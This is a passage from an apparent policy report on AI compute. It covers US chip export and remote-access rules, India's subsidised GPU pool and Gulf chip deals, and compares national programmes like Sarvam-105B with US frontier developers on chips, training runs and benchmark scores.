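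The rule also covers remote use. Chinese companies can avoid importing GPUs by renting them in another country, and many have. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a US licence to provide "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose what shoppers or social-media users see.

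The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 has about 989 × 16, or 15,800, units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, counted across all data centres that operate as one system. That is too few to train a frontier model but enough to train a useful smaller one, so the rule will affect more than the largest Chinese customers.

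Nvidia will require specialist AI cloud companies outside the US to use its software to verify where their chips are, so that US officials can audit them, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). A Korean news report, 박's *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (2026), says Malaysia is considering a law to supervise data centres and their use of advanced chips. It quotes a former Malaysian deputy trade minister who expects the US rule to reduce demand for AI computing across South-East Asia.

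The US also wants to sell more to countries it trusts. In April 2026 it opened applications for the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of US companies compete for federal help to sell foreign governments a package of chips, cloud services and models (CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026)). A package is convenient for a government with few engineers, but it makes individual parts harder to replace later, for example if the government wants to switch from an American model to a domestic one.

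### How the rules treat India

India isn't one of the five new countries or in the older groups that need licences, so an Indian cloud company can generally buy Nvidia's chips for its own customers without US permission. This is better than the second-group status India would have had under the 2025 framework, and better than Malaysia's or Saudi Arabia's position. That could change, because the US Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting other senior officials.

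India's idle GPUs are the most likely source of trouble, now that the Mission's providers are allowed to sell unused time abroad. *Hyperscaler Heaven?*, an October 2026 report by the research firm Rhodium Group, predicted that Chinese AI developers short of compute would want to rent India's spare capacity for as long as US rules allowed. Three weeks later, the US closed most of this gap in its rules. An Indian provider that wants to rent 1,000 H100s to a foreign customer now has to find out who ultimately owns that customer.

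The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that the consequences could include import restrictions and new licence requirements for the whole country. One careless sale by a provider could make chips harder to get for every Indian developer, so IndiaAI would be sensible to use its contracts to require providers to check foreign customers.

The rule restricts computing power supplied to Chinese companies, which is separate from Sarvam's sale of access to Chinese models. When Sarvam runs its own copy of DeepSeek's open-weight model for an Indian bank, DeepSeek gets no use of the chips.

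India has some bargaining power. Rhodium Group argues that the US needs places to build data centres and partners to sell its AI abroad, and that India's large IT companies can help with the selling. Rhodium expects India to ask for stable tariffs and dependable access to frontier models in return.

### What the Gulf states gave for their chips

The UAE and Saudi Arabia want far more chips than India's scheme has bought. They need American licences to get them, and both have made large concessions in return.

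The UAE began by loosening its ties with China. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Abu Dhabi company G42 in April 2024, G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems and had sold its stakes in Chinese companies. In May 2025 the US and UAE governments announced a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The White House said that the UAE would bring its security rules into line with America's and would build or finance data centres in the US at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

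American companies were to run much of the new capacity. That month, Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with one fifth going to G42 and four fifths to US companies.

The approvals came more slowly. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements. Each allowance equals roughly 88,000 H100s by peak speed, well above the cap that the abandoned framework would have set for a whole country. The announcement came a day after Saudi Arabia raised its pledge of investment in the US from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. The pledge probably helped secure approval, though it covers much more than AI.

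Despite the agreements, the November 2026 rule keeps both countries in the groups that need a licence, so the US can still slow or stop shipments if it thinks they have broken their promises. That may not trouble a government that mainly wants investment and a place in the world's data-centre business, but the deal works badly for one that wants independence from American decisions, because a larger national cluster needs more American approvals.

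India has made no comparable deal for the Mission's GPUs, which providers buy commercially. If it wanted hundreds of thousands of chips for a national programme, the main obstacles under current rules would be money and delivery times rather than licences.

### Where the chips have ended up

According to an estimate Epoch AI published in October 2026, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the US since 2022 and about 10% in China, leaving about 18% for all other countries combined. The estimate combines customs records of chip imports with data on domestic production, so China's share includes chips it makes itself.

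Customs records make it hard to tell where AI chips go. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that most international trade data use broad product codes that mix AI equipment with other electronics. The US has a narrower code for GPUs, but the imports recorded under it are far below what TSMC's production for Nvidia would suggest, probably because many GPUs cross the border inside servers and customs officers record them as something else. Analysts therefore have to estimate how much of a country's server trade is AI chips.

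Smuggling adds another source of error. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. It estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's compute. If customs records had placed all 660,000 in other countries, a recorded Chinese share of 10% of world compute would mean a true share of about 15%.

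Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) used a different method for an earlier count, *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They searched company announcements and other public sources for large AI clusters, and found that 75% of the clusters' computing power was in the US and 15% in China. They estimated that they had found only 10–20% of the world's total, and they left out any system with less than 1% of the power of the largest at the time. This cutoff probably understated the share of smaller countries, which tend to have smaller clusters.

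Both methods give the US a share of about three-quarters, so that figure is fairly reliable. Their estimates for other countries differ more. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* states that the US and China have 90% of the computing power needed for frontier AI, but its source is an Epoch AI article that Pilz led, so the 90% isn't separate evidence. The newer customs estimate gives the rest of the world almost twice as large a share, though still less than a fifth.

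These shares can change quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, about 60% of all the compute ever sold is less than a year old. If a country stopped buying chips, its share of the world total would fall by more than half within a year, even if it kept all the chips it had.

### Location, ownership and access

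A chip's location doesn't determine who owns it or who can use it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The similarity to the 72% of compute located in the US is a coincidence, since these companies also have data centres abroad and other companies own chips in the US. The ownership estimate draws on company disclosures and outside analysts' figures, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so its weaknesses differ from those of the customs data.

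Who owns the chips doesn't determine who uses them either, because most frontier developers rent the chips they train on. A startup in Bengaluru can in principle do the same, but the contracts differ in practice. A leading American developer can reserve whole data centres for years, while some users of India's portal have had to work with seven-day leases.

| Chips | Location | Owner or operator | Who can use them |
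|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | UK | University of Bristol, with public money | Projects chosen by public bodies |
| GPUs on India's portal | India | Indian cloud companies | Approved users, and now paying customers worldwide |
| An American company's data centre in India | India | The American company | Its customers, many of them abroad |
| Foreign cloud under Canada's fund | Outside Canada | Foreign cloud companies | The Canadian company that rents them, with a subsidy until April 2027 |

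Chatham House describes three tiers of compute in the UK's AI plan: capacity that the state owns or allocates, private capacity in the UK, and capacity abroad that Britain can use through partners. Only the first tier lets a minister give a startup a million GPU-hours without negotiating with the owner.

The same split between ownership and location appears throughout the industry. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and records which ones each country's companies control and which take place on its territory. Swiss companies control nine, but only one takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies control one, while four take place in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov point out that neither company ownership nor location by itself gives a government control.

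India could soon look more like Vietnam. Companies committed more than $300 billion to Indian data centres in the year to October 2026, attracted partly by a 20-year tax holiday. Rhodium Group expects these centres to serve mainly foreign cloud companies' customers worldwide. India's share of the world's chips could therefore rise steeply without Sarvam or a university laboratory getting any more GPU-hours.

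The Indian government could ask foreign companies to reserve some GPU-hours for domestic developers in return for the tax holiday. That would do little good now, because most of the portal's GPUs are idle. Reserving time on large connected clusters of the newest chips would be more useful, because the portal's scattered providers can't easily supply them.

A government still has some power over chips on its territory. It can tax the data centre, require sensitive data to stay in the country and, in an emergency, order the operator to give priority to domestic users. The US also has power over the data centre, through the company that owns it and the licences for its chips. In June 2026, the US showed how far it might use such powers when it restricted foreign access to two advanced American models.

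### Foreign partners in national projects

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) tracks projects that invest public money in domestic compute, models or data to reduce dependence on other countries. It excludes the US and China. By mid-2026 it listed 184 projects in 67 countries, up from one in January 2023. India had 11, more than any other country.

More than three-fifths of these projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partnerships include an American company. About half of the world's "sovereign" projects therefore have a known American partner. Nvidia supplies the GPUs for 45% of the infrastructure projects, probably an undercount because some entries don't name a chip supplier. The entry for a planned Spanish supercomputer for health research, for example, lists its accelerators as "not specified".

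The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% in April 2026 to 37% in the August update. Governments may be relying more on domestic companies, or newer projects may not have chosen their suppliers yet, since many are still at an early stage. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any national compute project outside China being wholly independent of American technology in the near term.

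The index counts projects, so it is a poor guide to how much compute each country has. It counts a French machine with 112 AMD chips the same as Abu Dhabi's Sovereign AI Cloud, which has more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Spending is far more concentrated than the number of projects suggests. Ten countries account for about 90% of the disclosed total, which includes money that governments have announced but not yet spent.

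The Abu Dhabi project shows how loosely governments use the word "sovereign". It keeps the emirate's data within its borders, but the American company Oracle runs the cloud. The budget is $3.54 billion, and 4,000 chips would cost only $200 million even at $50,000 each, so most of the money must go to other things. The index also includes SK Telecom's model for South Korea's contest, which the company trained on Nvidia H200s it had bought itself. Both projects depend on Nvidia for hardware, but SK Telecom can keep using its chips and its model without an American operator.

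Governments want this kind of control partly because US policy changed three times in under two years. A government planning a data centre that takes three years to build can't be confident about which rules will apply when it opens. Lawfare (2026) reports that many governments are hedging against the possibility that Washington will change the rules or restrict access.

Buying chips early gives some protection. If Washington stops further shipments, installed GPUs will stay useful until they fail or become too slow, whereas a foreign cloud company can close an account in a day. But a national developer needs new chips every few years to keep up, and it will again depend on American designers, Taiwanese factories and the export rules of the time to get them.

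## How large the gap is between national programmes and the largest US developers

India's subsidised pool has about 38,000 GPUs. OpenAI had the computing power of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly 46 times as much. Other reasonable comparisons put the gap at several hundred to one:

| What is compared | India | Largest US figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total chips | About 38,000 GPUs in the pool | OpenAI: 1.74 million H100-equivalents | 46 |
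| Largest single site | Sarvam's cluster: 4,096 H100s | Colossus 2: 1.5 million H100-equivalents | 370 |
| One training run | Sarvam-105B: 7.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Grok 4: 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 670 |
| Research compute | Sarvam's award: about $26 million | OpenAI in 2024: about $5 billion | 190 |

India's chips are spread across many data centres, so its gap with the largest US developers is wider when comparing largest clusters than when comparing total chips. Sarvam seems to have spent only a week or two pre-training its largest model, while the largest US training runs can use a much bigger cluster for months. Nearly all the US figures are estimates by Epoch AI, so a flaw in its methods could affect several rows.

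### Total chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute, owned or rented, five American developers were using in December 2025. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's peak speed with an H100's. A Google chip that performs 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026).

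| Developer | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Multiple of India's pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 42 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 31 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 26 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 16 |

The OpenAI estimate has the best support. The company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from this using Nvidia's hardware specifications. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that a separate calculation based on the $16 billion OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute that year gives a similar answer. The evidence on Anthropic is weaker and includes a power estimate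 from a rival's internal memo. Google DeepMind's range is wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its roughly five million H100-equivalents among DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products.

India's figure is also rough because official totals count every GPU as one, even though an L4 has about an eighth of an H100's peak speed and a B200 has about 2.3 times that of an H100. H100s and H200s made up about three-quarters of the first tender, so treating the pool as 38,000 H100s is a fair approximation. If the average chip were only half as fast as an H100, OpenAI's lead would be 92 to 1. If the unconfirmed July 2026 count of 62,000 GPUs were right and all of them were H100s, the lead would be 28 to 1.

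Much of OpenAI's compute serves its about one billion users. Epoch AI estimates that research and training used roughly half of that compute in 2025, or about 870,000 H100-equivalents, which is still 23 times India's whole pool. Many of India's GPUs also run finished models or sit idle.

European programmes have fewer chips than India's. OpenAI had about 160 times as much compute as Switzerland's Alps supercomputer and 320 times as much as Britain's Isambard-AI.

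These ratios are already out of date. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 budget. In May, Epoch AI thought OpenAI's computing power was on course to grow about fourfold again, which would give OpenAI around 7 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, more than 180 times India's pool.

### The largest single site

The largest known AI data centre is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Sarvam's 4,096 H100s come to 0.3% of that. Japan's ABCI 3.0 and Isambard-AI each come to about 0.4%, and Alps to 0.7%.

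Chinese companies have much larger sites than these public programmes, but smaller ones than the largest US developers. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That is roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, or 25 times the capacity of Sarvam's cluster.

Epoch AI estimates the size of many sites from satellite images, permits and cooling equipment. About 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Even if the estimate for Colossus 2 were 1.4 times the true value, the site would still be about 260 times as large as Sarvam's cluster.

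The chips at one site may not all be available for one training run. Epoch AI lists three users for Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding-tool maker Cursor), so each may be unable to use all 1.5 million H100-equivalents to train a single model. Sarvam, by contrast, could use its whole cluster. NVIDIA's *Sarvam Brings Sovereign AI to 1.4 Billion People* reports that training speed rose almost in proportion to the number of chips, up to more than 4,096 H100s on one InfiniBand network.

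The planned European gigafactories would close much of this gap if American sites stopped growing. A gigafactory with 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300s would have about 250,000 H100-equivalents, a sixth as many as Colossus 2. But Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and an American site had passed 250,000 H100-equivalents by June 2025.

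Few governments could afford to match the current record. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of building a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, about 35 times the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget. Hosting such a site is easier than paying for it. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's data centre in the UAE to reach 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026. But G42 owns the site and OpenAI is its listed user, so it adds little to what Emirati researchers can train.

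### One training run

Sarvam has published enough about its largest model for outsiders to estimate the pre-training compute. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-105B* gives the number of active parameters as 10.3 billion, and Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* gives the amount of training data as 12 trillion tokens. The standard formula then gives:

$$6 \times 10.3 \times 10^{9} \times 12 \times 10^{12} \approx 7.4 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

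At 35% utilisation, the run takes about 600,000 H100-hours, or six days on 4,096 GPUs. At 20%, which is closer to what some smaller teams achieve, it takes about 1.04 million hours, or eleven days. At the six-month price of ₹139 per GPU-hour, it would have cost between ₹8 crore and ₹15 crore ($0.9–1.5 million).

The largest training run with a public estimate is Grok 4, which SpaceXAI, then called xAI, released in July 2025. Epoch AI puts it at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The next table shows how long Sarvam's cluster would need for this and some other models at 35% utilisation, ignoring limits on memory:

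| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of Sarvam-105B | Time on 4,096 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-105B (pre-training) | 7.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1 | 6 days |
| Beam (pre-training) | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 4.5 | 27 days |
| Apertus 70B | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 8.5 | 51 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 51 | 10 months |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 670 | 11 years |

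The ratio for Grok 4 is somewhat too high, because Epoch AI aims to count all of a model's training, while the Sarvam figure leaves out post-training. Sarvam used reinforcement learning but hasn't published how much compute it took.

Cluster size explains only part of the gap, and longer training explains most of the rest. SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 had about 200,000 H100-equivalents in February 2025, 49 times as many as Sarvam's cluster. At 35% utilisation, Colossus 1 would have needed 84 days for a run the size of Grok 4, 14 times as long as the six days for Sarvam-105B. Multiplied together, these two differences roughly match the 670-fold gap in training compute between the two models.

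Sarvam could therefore have trained a much larger model. Its award of 17.7 million GPU-hours was enough for about 2.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at 35% utilisation, 30 times what Sarvam-105B's pre-training took. Pre-training both that model and the company's smaller 30B model accounts for only 4–8% of the award. Sarvam AI says it trained both models on IndiaAI compute and will move to significantly larger ones now that its methods work. So caution, a shortage of good data and the need for experiments probably limited the size of Sarvam-105B, as well as the number of chips.

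A training run as large as Grok 4's would need about 400 million H100-hours. Even at India's low six-month price, this would cost ₹5,600 crore ($590 million), more than the Mission's entire compute allocation.

Nobody outside the companies knows how large the biggest training runs of 2026 were, and Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025. It estimates that the training compute of the largest models has grown 5× a year over the long run. At that rate, the largest run would have reached about 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP by July 2026, about 3,400 times the compute used to train Sarvam-105B.

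That extrapolation may be too high, since developers don't always make their next model bigger. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern of earlier GPT models, but reports that OpenAI broke the pattern. Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick, in a correction reproduced on Willison's blog, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Some leading models of early 2025 were therefore much closer than Grok 4 to what a national programme could train.

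### Compute for experiments

A developer has to learn what to train before it trains it. Engineers test mixtures of data, compare designs on small models, generate synthetic text and sometimes train large models that the company never releases. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates how much three companies spent on this work:

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
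|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Epoch AI estimated the cost of their final training runs from the FLOP used to train each published model, assuming 15–35% utilisation for most training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. The spending totals are therefore more reliable than the shares attributed to final runs.

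In theory, companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments because they can copy what has already worked, but three companies are too few to show how much this saves. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with the theory. Anthropic has also accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude to use as training material, which would be another way to save on research. However, about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost comes from one video model whose size is very uncertain. Without that model and the others in its family, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, almost the same as Z.ai's.

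These shares suggest that a government should budget for several times the compute used in the final training run. If that run is 10–23% of the total, a project built around a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (800,000 H100-hours) needs roughly 3.5 million to 8 million H100-hours in total.

If a British startup divided its maximum of 1 million free GPU-hours as these three companies did, it would have between 100,000 and 230,000 left for its final run. At 35% utilisation, that is enough for about 1.2–2.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, at most two-fifths of the compute used to pre-train Sarvam-105B. The startup could train a much larger model by putting all its hours into one run, but it would have to rely on a published recipe and hope that nothing important went wrong.

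Epoch AI warns that its shares measure spending, and that experiments usually do less arithmetic per GPU than final runs. This caveat matters less to a developer with a fixed grant of GPU-hours, because failed jobs use up the grant just as successful ones do.

By this standard, Sarvam's award was generous. Sarvam-105B would need about 2.6 million to 6.2 million GPU-hours in total, and the company received 17.7 million. Some of the rest presumably went to the 30B model, post-training and synthetic data, and some chips may have been idle. New teams also use GPU-hours learning to operate the machines, and NVIDIA reports that Sarvam's earlier clusters were unreliable during month-long runs.

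National programmes are still far from matching OpenAI's research budget. OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 cost about as much as India has allocated to compute over five years (roughly $480 million), and the company spent $4.5 billion more on other research compute. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

MiniMax is a more realistic target. India's compute allocation averages about $97 million a year, around two-thirds of what MiniMax spent on R&D compute in the year before it went public. India could support one developer on nearly that scale, but only if it gave up most of its other projects.

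### If India's chips were one cluster

Suppose India's 38,000 GPUs were all H100s on one fast network, and one developer could use them for 90 days. At 35% utilisation, they would perform

$$38{,}000 \times 90 \times 24 \times 3{,}600 \times 989 \times 10^{12} \times 0.35 \approx 10^{26} \text{ FLOP}$$

This is 140 times the compute used to pre-train Sarvam-105B, more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet took, and a fifth of what Grok 4 took. At a rental price of ₹139 per chip-hour, the run would cost about ₹1,140 crore ($120 million), a quarter of the Mission's compute budget. India has approved enough money for the run but has no machine that could carry it out.

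The main obstacle is that the chips are in different places. Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity* lists 14 providers with data centres in Mumbai, Navi Mumbai, Hyderabad, Bengaluru, Noida and Jamnagar. The average is about 2,700 GPUs per provider. Frontier developers have begun to consider spreading a training run over several clusters, and some training methods exchange data less often, but separate companies would have to build the links and agree on who fixes a failure.

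The pool also mixes processors from Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Amazon and Google, Business Standard reported in October 2026. Each maker has its own software, so engineers would have to adapt the training program to each type of chip and check that the results are consistent. In a synchronised run, faster chips sit idle until slower ones finish, unless engineers divide the work unevenly. L4s, which are inference chips, would add almost nothing to the run.

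Finally, the pool is meant for many users. Giving every GPU to one developer for three months would leave the others with none, but most of the chips are idle, so this would displace less work than it might seem.

The largest block of chips that India is known to have assigned to one developer is Sarvam's 4,096 H100s, which can perform about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 90 days. Splitting up the pool therefore reduces the largest possible training run by a factor of about nine.

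India could recover much of this with its planned purchase of time on 10,000 new GPUs. If the government required one provider to install them all as a single cluster of B200s, they could perform about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 90 days, more than half of what the entire existing pool could do as one machine. But few Indian companies could bid for such a contract, so the government would probably pay more per hour. The scheme would also depend heavily on one supplier.

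### How quickly a fixed pool falls behind

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% range of 4–6×, according to Epoch AI. In July 2025, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP used a fifth as much compute as the largest known run. If the trend has continued, that fraction fell to 1/25 by July 2026 and will be about 1/125 by July 2027. Growth of 4–6× a year would put the 2027 figure between 1/80 and 1/180.

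Spending drives most of this growth. Epoch AI finds that the cost of frontier training runs rises about 3.5× a year and that a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 1.5 times as much performance each year. Together these account for the fivefold growth:

$$3.5 \times 1.49 \approx 5.2$$

A government that spends the same amount on new chips every year gets about 50% more computing power from each year's purchase than from the last, but still falls behind the frontier by a factor of about 3.4 a year. One that just keeps its old chips falls behind by a factor of five a year.

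Governments that rent may not even get the 50%. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that GPU-hour prices had risen about 30% that year, probably because OpenAI and Anthropic were buying so much capacity. India's fixed L1 prices protect its users from the increase for now, but they give providers a reason to prefer other customers.

Cost growth has accelerated. In an earlier study, Epoch AI found that the hardware and energy cost of frontier runs had grown 2.4× a year since 2016, and predicted that the largest would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Grok 4's 400 million H100-hours would already have cost $600 million to $1.2 billion at the hourly price of $1.50 to $3.00 that Epoch AI assumed for MiniMax and Z.ai. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure was almost $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, Anthropic spends as much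 as India's five-year compute allocation in less than five days.

India's pool will probably grow too. In July 2026 the IT minister said India would add to its computing capacity, according to Times of Oman's *India to Augment AI Compute Capacity, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026). The planned 10,000 GPUs would increase the number of chips by about 26%. At 4× a year, OpenAI's compute grows by 26% every two months. Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it ships the equivalent of India's whole pool in less than two days.

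The leading developers can't keep increasing their compute this fast forever. OpenAI and Anthropic used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and their compute has been growing faster than the total. Epoch AI calculates that if they quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples, they will use about 80% of it within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as chip production allows. Investors may stop funding this growth sooner, since yearly spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion.

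Even after a slowdown of this kind, national programmes would have to grow quickly to keep the gap from widening. If the leading developers' compute tripled each year, in line with the world's, India would have to triple its pool every year to stay 46 times behind OpenAI.

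## What limited compute does to the capability of national models

Sarvam-105B used about 1/670 as much compute as Grok 4, yet it matches much larger models on some mathematics tests, though it falls well behind them on real software work. South Korea's best early model shows the same pattern, because a small compute budget limits some abilities much more than others.

### What a small budget forces

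A developer with a fixed compute budget has to halve the number of active parameters to double the number of training tokens. Sarvam settled on 10.3 billion active parameters, a tenth of the model's total. A model can make up for some of the lost parameters by writing out longer reasoning before it answers, which moves part of the computation from training to inference.

Limited compute also means smaller experiments. A trial run with 1% of Sarvam-105B's pre-training compute takes about 6,000 H100-hours, and a hundred such trials use as much compute as the final run. A trial with 1% of Grok 4's compute uses nearly seven times as much as Sarvam-105B's entire pre-training. Some changes to a model help at small scale but not at large scale, or the reverse, and only developers with big clusters can find out which.

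Limited compute probably restricts reinforcement learning most. It needs many attempts, which take a lot of compute for software tasks because a single attempt can involve a long series of edits and test runs. Reinforcement learning also uses chips less efficiently. Epoch AI assumes utilisation of 5–20% for it in its cost estimates, compared with 15–35% for pre-training. Based on the chips' peak speed, the four weeks that Reflection spent on reinforcement learning for Beam come to about 18 million H100-hours, as much as Sarvam's whole award.

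Sarvam AI saved a lot of compute by choosing training problems carefully. Its training program compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces the better ones, so the model learns nothing from problems it always or never solves. The company removed those problems beforehand and gave the most attempts to problems the model solved some of the time. But an attempt at a long software task still takes far more compute than an attempt at a maths problem with one checkable answer.

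A small developer also struggles to serve many people. Sarvam has access to about 2,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to Dhruvaraj (2026), *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* If these are B200s and all of them served users, they would support about 5 million people at OpenAI's 2025 ratio of users to chips. ChatGPT had 330 million monthly users in India in May 2026. Sarvam's models are smaller and cheaper to run, so the real number could be several times higher. Even then, Sarvam would have far fewer users than ChatGPT, and therefore less revenue to spend on training and less evidence of where its model fails. Its revenue in the year to March 2026 was ₹45.1 crore ($4.8 million).

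### Sarvam-105B's results in March 2026

When Sarvam released the model's weights, it published scores against three open-weight models of similar size (GLM-4.5-Air, gpt-oss-120B and Qwen3-Next-80B) and several larger ones. The table gives a selection, in per cent:

| Test | Task | Sarvam-105B | Best of similar size | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 88.3 | 90.0 | 70.5 |
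| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge across many subjects | 81.7 | 82.7 | 83.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 78.7 | 80.1 | 75.4 |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts online | 49.5 | 38.0 | 14.7 |
| τ²-bench | Using tools to help a customer | 68.3 | 65.8 | 64.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real bugs in software | 45.0 | 60.9 | 66.6 |

The model is within two points of the best in its size class on mathematics, knowledge and science, and ahead on web search and customer service. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to edit a real program until hidden tests pass, it trails Claude 4 Sonnet, which was then ten months old, by more than 21 points.

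Sarvam published two different SWE-bench scores for Qwen3-Next. Its blog post gives 34.46, which would put Sarvam-105B third of the four similar-sized models, while its model card gives 60.9, which puts Sarvam-105B last. Either way, SWE-bench, which tests fixing software, is Sarvam-105B's weakest result in the table.

Sarvam says its model, Sarvam-105B, won an average of 90% of comparisons in Indian languages, and 84% on science, mathematics and coding. The company built the test from 110 English prompts, 50 of them general chat and 20 each on science, mathematics and coding. It translated each prompt into 22 Indian languages, in both native and Latin script, to produce 4,840 versions. For each prompt, Google's Gemini 3 compared two models' answers and chose a winner based on fluency, correct language and script, usefulness and verbosity. It was given an English reference answer from Claude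 Opus 4 for judging usefulness.

This is a reasonable way to test everyday chat, and including Latin script reflects how many Indians type. But a win rate depends on the opponents, and translated English prompts can't show whether a model knows Indian law or farming. The judge may also be less reliable in a language such as Santali, which has little written text to train on.

### Where those scores stand in late 2026

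Outside testers have been less impressed. Sarvam-105B scored 18 in April 2026 on the Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge, according to Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026). Four open-weight models of roughly similar size scored between 22 and 33. The highest scorer, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, uses about half as many parameters per token as Sarvam-105B. On a hard test of coding in a terminal, Sarvam-105B scored 1.5%, against 20.5% for GLM-4.5-Air. It also tended to give a wrong answer when it should have declined to answer. But it beat GLM-4.5-Air on the index's agentic tasks, in which a model works through several steps using tools, and this supports Sarvam's own strong results in that area.

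The index has since changed to harder tests, and Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam* page listed no score on the new version in November.

NVIDIA and the Indian research group AI4Bharat ran the most useful test of Indian languages for *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026). They compared a newer version of Sarvam-105B with nine other open-weight models, including two of Google's Gemma 4 models. All the scores below are for work in Indian languages, rounded to whole numbers:

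| Test | Sarvam-105B | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics, four attempts) | 94 | 94 | 93 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 72 | 84 | 80 |
| Physics from India's engineering entrance exam | 67 | 91 | 88 |
| MILU 1.5 (questions from Indian exams) | 84 | 88 | 86 |
| IndicQuest v2 (knowledge about India) | 51 | 62 | 58 |
| Indic Translation Bench (from English) | 82 | 59 | 53 |
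| Sarvam's own test (average of four qualities) | 81 | 77 | 72 |

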